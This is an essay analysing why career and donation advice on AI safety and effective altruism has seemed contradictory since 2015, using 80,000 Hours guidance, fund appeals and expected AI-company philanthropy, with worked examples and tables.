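How soon powerful AI will arrive matters too. Suppose the graduate thinks there is a 20% chance each year that it will become too late for her work to matter. A year of work done three years from now then has a 51% chance of coming in time, so waiting would have to make her about twice as productive to be worthwhile. If the yearly chance is 5%, she would need to become only 17% more productive. But this comparison only applies if somebody would hire her today. Otherwise, her alternative to getting experience elsewhere is more unsuccessful applications.

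80,000 Hours no longer gives everyone the same advice. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026) is a May 2026 interview with Todd about his new careers book. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he described three scenarios, ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and explained why not everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. A senior official may have great influence now, while a recent graduate may have more in several years.

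*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, from late 2025, advises people to start on the work they want to do and to treat jobs and fellowships as possible help with their own plans. One reader agreed but suggested keeping a paid job and finding 4 to 8 hours a week for this work. Over 50 weeks that comes to 200 to 400 hours, about what the 2019 applicant spent on applications. The applicant would end up with something to show employers, though they might still struggle to get anyone to look at it. The advice is much harder to follow for someone with young children or a demanding job.

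### Where to apply

In its 2018 clarification, 80,000 Hours warned against treating effective altruist nonprofits as the main alternative to earning to give, saying that universities, government and relevant companies could take far more people. A recruiter at Open Philanthropy called stories like the 2019 applicant's "unnerving", then made the same point to the applicant and recommended looking beyond the 20 most competitive jobs. One suggestion was to train in cybersecurity, where the recruiter said the worst outcome was being highly paid and in great demand.

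People who apply to the nonprofits anyway often have understandable reasons. The nonprofits are few and easy to find, their goals are clear, and 80,000 Hours knows them best. The 2019 applicant also admitted that getting a job at one would have felt like having "made it", while studying machine learning would have meant years of hard work before contributing anything.

Aiming at specialist nonprofits is right for someone who has a skill they lack, such as field-building. In its current careers guidance, 80,000 Hours says that some of the most promising field-building posts are hard to fill because many qualified people prefer direct work. It also warns that field-building experience counts for relatively little outside AI safety, which should worry a 22-year-old more than a manager with an established career. Job-seekers interested in these nonprofits can't rely on advertisements alone. *Why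 experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* guesses that 30 to 50% of paid roles never go through an open hiring round.

The advice to seek jobs in government and companies is right if safety nonprofits have enough good applicants but too few people to supervise them. It suits someone early in her career, because a large employer is more likely to have managers and formal training. She may also make more difference there, because the runner-up for a ministry job may never have thought about the risks from AI, while the runner-up at a safety nonprofit with many good applicants probably shares her concerns and would do nearly as well as she would.

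Good openings can appear in unexpected places, but few graduates can plan for them. LGlez noted that Spain became unusually important to the EU's AI Act because it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU at a crucial stage of the negotiations. She also thought a handful of people had made a big difference to the law, partly because so few others with their concerns were working on it.

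### After the correction

The advice has become more specific. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, now suggests looking at government and start-ups, lists some jobs mainly because they teach useful skills, and considers earning to give the best option for many people. LGlez wrote that the scarce groups were managers, researchers with their own ideas, founders, communications specialists, people who support others' work, and generalists who need little supervision. The last group is still vague, because many graduates would call themselves competent generalists and only an employer can tell them whether they need too much supervision.

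The old language also remains in use. 80,000 Hours said in 2018 that it would aim to replace "talent constraints" with a more specific phrase, but in the 2025 exchange a member of its staff described the world's problems as "talent-constrained". Its guidance can still be read either way. It describes research on humanity's biggest strategic questions as very neglected, with perhaps only dozens of dedicated researchers, so extra effort could make a large difference. The same profile lists "very few organisations and jobs" as a drawback. Both statements can be true, and stating them together is an improvement on 2015, but a reader who notices only the first could make the same mistake as the 2019 applicant.

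Job-seekers still complain. In September 2025, guneyulasturker welcomed rejected applicants "to the club" in *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?*. In February 2026, a reader called Nicolae asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why people with elite credentials struggled to get jobs in fields that supposedly needed them. If only a few people would get paid jobs and most would have to help indirectly, Nicolae wanted 80,000 Hours to say so plainly.

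Barnes replied that strong applicants often lack the knowledge or particular skills a job requires, and that employers may not be able to manage more staff. Nicolae answered that technology companies had hired quickly during the pandemic and trained imperfect candidates because they really needed staff. Those companies had far more managers than a nonprofit with nine staff. But Nicolae also asked why funders didn't spend more on management and training if a lack of them was preventing hiring, which is a fair question if the money is available.

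Another commenter compared the calls for more people to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The dish may be as good as advertised, but everyone else has wasted a trip. The commenter wanted the advertising to continue but to mention the limit. Someone else worried that any such warning would put off the rare people employers most need. Scott Alexander made a similar complaint about the 2026 appeal for grantmakers, saying that advertisements should mention the experience required.

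A parent trying to change careers explained why this mattered. The parent had little time for applications because of small children and a demanding job, and had no degree from a top college. The parent wanted to know before applying whether employers could fill their posts with recent graduates of elite colleges.

Complaints alone don't prove that the correction failed, because people who find work quickly have less reason to write about their search. Frustration is also common elsewhere. *‘It feels challenging to break through’* (Munis, 2026) reported that two-thirds of recruiters had more trouble finding qualified people, while 80% of job-seekers felt unprepared to find a job. A better test would be to ask people who have just read the advice to estimate their chances of getting an offer within a year, then compare their estimates with what happens. If those estimates were accurate, 80,000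 Hours could encourage applications without misleading people, even though most would still be rejected.

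## Why did funding advice contradict itself?

Donors, like job-seekers, have received contradictory advice. In 2015, Todd thought too many people were earning to give. In 2023, a fund that supported AI safety researchers asked for donations because it could not afford grants its managers wanted to make. By 2026, some writers were urging small donors to give immediately, while the field's largest funder had more money than its staff could spend.

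### The 2015 advice on earning to give

Todd's case for AI safety relied heavily on one round of grants. Elon Musk gave $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy then added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. If $11 million could pay for every good proposal, another donor would add little. Todd thought higher salaries wouldn't help much either.

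This is fair evidence that few people were proposing good AI safety research that year, but it doesn't show why. Todd reported that some funders doubted whether the research could make any progress. His other examples were two institutes that had just received large grants, so they didn't include any group that had tried to raise money and failed.

Todd had spotted a similar flaw in an argument on the other side. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum had argued that 50 to 80% of people in the movement should eventually earn to give, because the Against Malaria Foundation needed only a couple of staff to spend millions of dollars. Todd replied that GiveWell had recommended the foundation because it needed money more than people. Someone who started from GiveWell itself, which needed staff more than money, would reach the opposite conclusion.

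In the 2015 article, 80,000 Hours advised less earning to give, fewer new fundraising projects and more direct work. But it said earning to give still looked promising for people who were exceptionally well suited to a very high-paying job, already doing well in one, or unsure which cause to support. It also made sense for people who wanted to devote only part of their resources to doing good, since giving away 30% of an income is easier than doing 30% of a job. The advice did not apply to every cause. Charities campaigning against factory farming had plenty of volunteers but no money to hire them, and cash transfers to poor households could absorb huge sums.

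Todd expected the imbalance to grow. Open Philanthropy was giving tens of millions of dollars a year and planned to give hundreds of millions, and he knew of nothing that would increase the number of capable workers as quickly.

### More money, then less

By July 2021, the imbalance looked larger. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd roughly estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism as a whole, not just AI safety, and that this sum had grown by 37% a year since 2015. He estimated that the movement had about 7,400 active members and that their number had recently grown by 10 to 20% a year.

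Todd called the difference a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with rounded numbers. If donors employ 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each, they spend $225 million a year. But donors with $50 billion can spend 2% of it, or $1 billion, every year indefinitely, which leaves $775 million a year unused. The same calculation for 2015 left $125 million unused.

He concluded that the movement most needed people who could think of large projects, run them or evaluate them for funders. He thought one more person suited to such a role was typically worth more than a new donor giving $3 million a year. He wrote that the relative value of earning to give had fallen further, though medium-sized donors could still find opportunities that were impractical for the largest ones.

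Todd said in both 2015 and 2021 that people were scarcer than money, but the kind of people he described as scarce had changed. In 2015, he said few people were interested in AI safety research, so a donor to AI safety would have concluded that the field needed more researchers. In 2021, he guessed that 1,000 members of the movement were looking for early-career jobs, and estimated that employers advertised about 240 suitable ones a year. He thought there were so few jobs partly because there were too few leaders to create them, so a donor would have concluded that the field needed more leaders and grantmakers.

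More than a third of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd had warned that its value could easily fall by 80%. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known founder, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

The following summer, the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants mainly to reduce risks from AI and biotechnology, published an appeal on the EA Forum. It wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months and expected about $700,000 from individuals. Open Philanthropy had offered to add $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million, so the fund expected $2.1 million in total and was $4.1 million short. Its managers attributed much of the fall in donations to the FTX crash, which had also left other organisations looking for money.

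Lawrence Chan assessed a batch of the fund's AI safety applications and wanted to approve between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund could afford. Another manager, Oliver Habryka, said that many good applications came from participants in MATS who wanted to continue their research. These accounts are much stronger evidence of a lack of money than complaints from job-seekers, because someone had already assessed the proposals and wanted to pay for them. But the managers had set the standard for approval themselves and were trying to raise money.

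Todd's calculation would not have predicted this shortage. Without FTX's $16.5 billion, his estimate of donors' wealth falls to $29.6 billion, and 2% of that is $592 million a year. Employing 30% of 7,400 people costs $222 million a year, which leaves an overhang of $370 million. The fund's shortfall was about four days' worth of that overhang. The remaining fortunes had probably shrunk too, since technology shares had done badly, but a more basic problem is that the calculation measures donors' wealth, and an applicant gets money only if a particular donor decides to give it to her.

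By mid-September 2023, the fund had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching funds. Linchuan Zhang, one of its managers, wrote that the fund was no longer "very funding constrained" for the six months in question but was "still funding constrained", because it could make good grants with more money. The match was full by December, according to *EA Funds organisational update*. In the same update, Caleb Parikh, who ran the fund's parent organisation, said he had found it hard to hire fund managers. His organisation was short of both money and grantmakers in the same year.

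Todd was recommending donations to AI safety by December 2024. He observed in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that the field had grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT and that its funding had not kept pace. More than half of the field's philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Good Ventures had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and outreach to high-school students. It also could not give to political campaigns, and many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

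Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated from his work advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund that they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in the round but gave more than $19 million, and some funding gaps still remained.

### The money expected in 2026

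Available funding then rose sharply. Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its commitments to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give around $1 billion in 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years.

Much of the expected money depends on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic. In Asterisk's July 2026 discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders at perhaps $400 billion. He thought donors might spend around 10% of this a year, but stressed the uncertainty. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that the wealthy had historically given only 1 to 1.5% a year. Bridgespan (2026)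 reports a steady 1.2% among American households with at least $500 million.

The annual total depends heavily on the rate. At 10%, $400 billion produces $40 billion a year, and at 1.2% it produces $4.8 billion. If 5% of that went to AI safety (an invented share), the field would gain $2 billion a year at the higher rate and $240 million at the lower one. Two billion dollars is twice what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026, and $240 million is about a quarter of it.

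Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, but most of the charitable money is not yet available. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports one estimate that valued the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts at $156 billion when the shares cost about $95. Every $1 change in the share price therefore adds or removes about $1.6 billion. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their shares, but these promises are not legally binding. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November. Not all the money will go to AI safety. The first $500,000 of a new $50 million commitment by the company went to four San Francisco Bay Area charities, including a food bank.

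A replacement for the Long-Term Future Fund opened in August 2026, before the shares were on sale. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the field has too few organisations to use the coming money, and that good founders are hard to find. Yet the new fund was itself asking for donations, because it had about $1 million and believed it could use several times more. These positions are consistent, because a small early grant can persuade someone to leave a safe job and try to start an organisation. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the old fund closed because its managers had decided to step back. It had not run out of money this time.

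The main estimates since 2015 therefore measured quite different things:

| Year | What writers were counting | Amount | Advice they drew from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Grants in one round of AI safety proposals | $11 million | Less earning to give |
| 2021 | Wealth committed to effective altruism | $46 billion | Become a leader or grantmaker |
| 2023 | One fund's shortfall over six months | $4.1 million | Donate now |
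| 2024 | One fund's grants, which still left gaps | $19 million | Support groups that Good Ventures won't |
| 2026 | Charitable assets tied to two AI companies | $400 billion | Prepare organisations to use it |

Some of the changes were real. FTX's money disappeared, many more people entered AI safety after ChatGPT, and Coefficient Giving increased its grants. But the 2021 and 2023 figures could both have been right at the same time, since a movement can have billionaires while one of its funds runs short of money. The 2024 advice is similarly compatible with the 2015 advice, because Todd had moved from asking whether the field could use more money to asking which groups could not get it.

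### Opposite readings of the same facts

People often take the existence of capable job-seekers as proof that AI safety lacks money, because employers could hire them if donors gave more. Others take it as proof that the field cannot recognise or supervise good people, in which case more money for salaries would go unspent.

In the invented field described earlier, either side could easily be wrong about the cause of the problem. The field had 60 suitable applicants and 40 funded posts, but employers made only 18 hires because they could assess only 300 of the 1,000 applicants. A rejected applicant would notice the 42 suitable people without jobs and blame donors, while a donor would notice the 22 empty posts and blame a lack of good applicants.

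Suppose donors had paid for only ten posts. Employers would hire ten people and leave 50 suitable applicants without jobs, which would feel much the same to the applicants. But employers would also have found eight suitable people they could not pay, and funding eight more posts would get them all hired. To distinguish the two cases, a donor can ask whether employers have candidates or projects they have already approved but cannot afford. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had applications its managers wanted to fund but could not. In 2026 Coefficient Giving had the money but too few people to assess proposals.

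Unspent money is just as ambiguous. There may be too few people with good projects, nobody may have had time to assess the projects that exist, or the funder may have chosen to wait. Open Philanthropy, for example, was giving $200 million to $300 million a year across all its causes by 2017, then held its giving steady for several years to evaluate its work and train staff. In 2021 Todd estimated that effective altruist donors were spending about 1% of their committed wealth a year, while the median leader in a 2020 survey had favoured 3%. If the leaders were right, the movement was spending too slowly, but the gap alone does not show whether it lacked projects, grantmakers or willingness to spend.

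The same disagreement can arise over a single employer. Joey, who ran an anti-poverty charity, said it struggled to find senior staff. A reader suspected that the charity lacked money for salaries instead, since it paid no more than $50,000.

### Which spending fits which claim

A donor who believes AI safety is short of people still has to decide what to fund. Each of the four claims supports a different use of money, and money spent on the wrong one may achieve almost nothing.

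| Claim | What a donor could pay for | When it would do little good |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant shortage | Advertising, talks and university groups | Employers already reject many suitable people |
| Skills mismatch | Training for particular vacancies | Employers cannot say which skill is missing |
| Senior shortage | Recruiting leaders from other fields, or hiring staff to free senior people's time | The recruits come from other safety groups |
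| Lack of vetting and training capacity | Assessors, mentors and shared evaluations | Approved people are waiting for salaries |

Outreach is the easiest to measure because an organiser can count how many people attended an event. Joey complained that groups building the effective altruism movement relied too much on such numbers, when he mostly needed excellent senior staff. His own charity offered internships designed to prepare someone for a specific later job. A donor could pay for something similar in AI safety, such as six months of training for someone likely to become a head of operations. An employer would agree in advance which skills the trainee needed.

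Funders can also support senior people by making it less risky for them to start something. The Transformative AI Fund plans to make most of its grants below $150,000, and notes that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. It expects most of these grants to achieve little and hopes a few will succeed spectacularly. The grants make sense if potential founders are staying in secure jobs for lack of early money, but they will mostly pay for weak projects if the field has few people capable of founding projects.

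Paying for two things together can work better than paying for only one. In the invented field, 300 more assessments alone add only two hires, because the supervisors run out of places. But 100 more assessments and one more supervisor add six hires, because employers then find 24 suitable people and have 24 places. A donor who pays only for assessors could conclude that assessment is a poor use of money, although her grant would have worked well alongside one for a supervisor.

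If the field lacks money, the best donation may be a salary or grant for someone an employer or fund has already approved.

### Small donors and large funders

Large funders have good reasons to pass over grants that would be excellent for a small donor to make. If a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving moves $30 million in her first year, the low end of Muehlhauser's estimate, and works 1,600 hours, she moves an average of $18,750 an hour. A $25,000 grant that takes ten hours to assess uses time in which she would normally move $187,500. A small donor couldn't move that much money in ten hours, and one who already knows the applicant may need only an hour to assess the grant.

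Some recipients need donors other than the big funders. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) points out that METR, as an independent evaluator, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation. It also says that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision and may miss an opportunity in that time. Its author works in AI safety communications, policy and field-building, and so is not a neutral judge of where donations should go.

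Politics is another exception. American law limits what one person can give directly to a candidate's campaign, so a billionaire cannot replace a hundred ordinary donors. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* puts the limit at $7,000 and reports that Anthropic employees had made 302 political donations, worth more than $880,000 in total, by the end of March 2026. American charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts also face strict limits on lobbying, so *Stop donating to AI safety research* urges donors to give up the tax deduction and support advocacy groups, arguing that research is comparatively well funded. Whether supporting advocacy is better depends on how much the lobbying achieves, which is hard to measure.

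Coefficient Giving agrees that other donors can sometimes get more for their money. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, it says it can typically point them to gifts that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in the area. It wants to attract those donors, so it has a reason to make the figure high, but its estimate is not far from Todd's.

Small donors can also waste money by paying for something a large funder would have supported anyway. Let V be the good that a dollar does at a particular group, and F the good that the large funder would do with a dollar it saved. If a is the chance that the large funder would have paid, then

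good done by a donated dollar = (1 − a)V + aF.

Suppose a dollar does 2 units of good at the group (V) and a dollar saved by the large funder does 1 unit (F). If the funder would never support the group, the donated dollar does 2 units of good. If there is a 90% chance that it would, the donated dollar does only 1.1 units. If the saved dollar would also sit unspent for years, F might be 0.5, and the donated dollar would do only 0.65 units. Unspent money at a large funder therefore makes gifts to the groups it likes much less useful, but does not reduce the value of gifts to groups it cannot or will not support.

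In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered the Long-Term Future Fund matching money instead of a fixed grant, partly because under the old arrangement an extra dollar from the public could have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. With matching, each $1 from a donor brought in another $2 until the match reached its limit. That was not $3 of new money, though, because Open Philanthropy would eventually have spent its $2 on something else.

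Many small donors don't know which groups the large funders will reject. The announcement of the Transformative AI Fund argues that individuals should give through a fund, because they mostly hear about groups with communications staff, which tend to need money least. *We need unhobbled donors* recommends giving directly, because pooled funds average out donors' different views. The fund is probably the better choice for someone with no special knowledge, while a direct gift is probably better for someone who knows a promising founder well. Todd suggested that small donors could find such founders early and introduce them to Open Philanthropy, which would have the money to expand their projects.

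Timing also helps explain why advice given in 2026 could seem contradictory. A donor with $50,000 in savings can pay for a project before the Anthropic employees can sell their shares. A student who starts a career in finance that year in order to donate won't have $50,000 to give until later, when the field may have far more money. So "give now" can be good advice for the donor even if earning to give is a poor choice for the student.

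The student's choice looks better if the expected money never comes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes doubts about how much money will be available, and reports a charity director's view that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. A donor who can wait might therefore give part of her savings now and keep the rest until she sees how much the new shareholders give.
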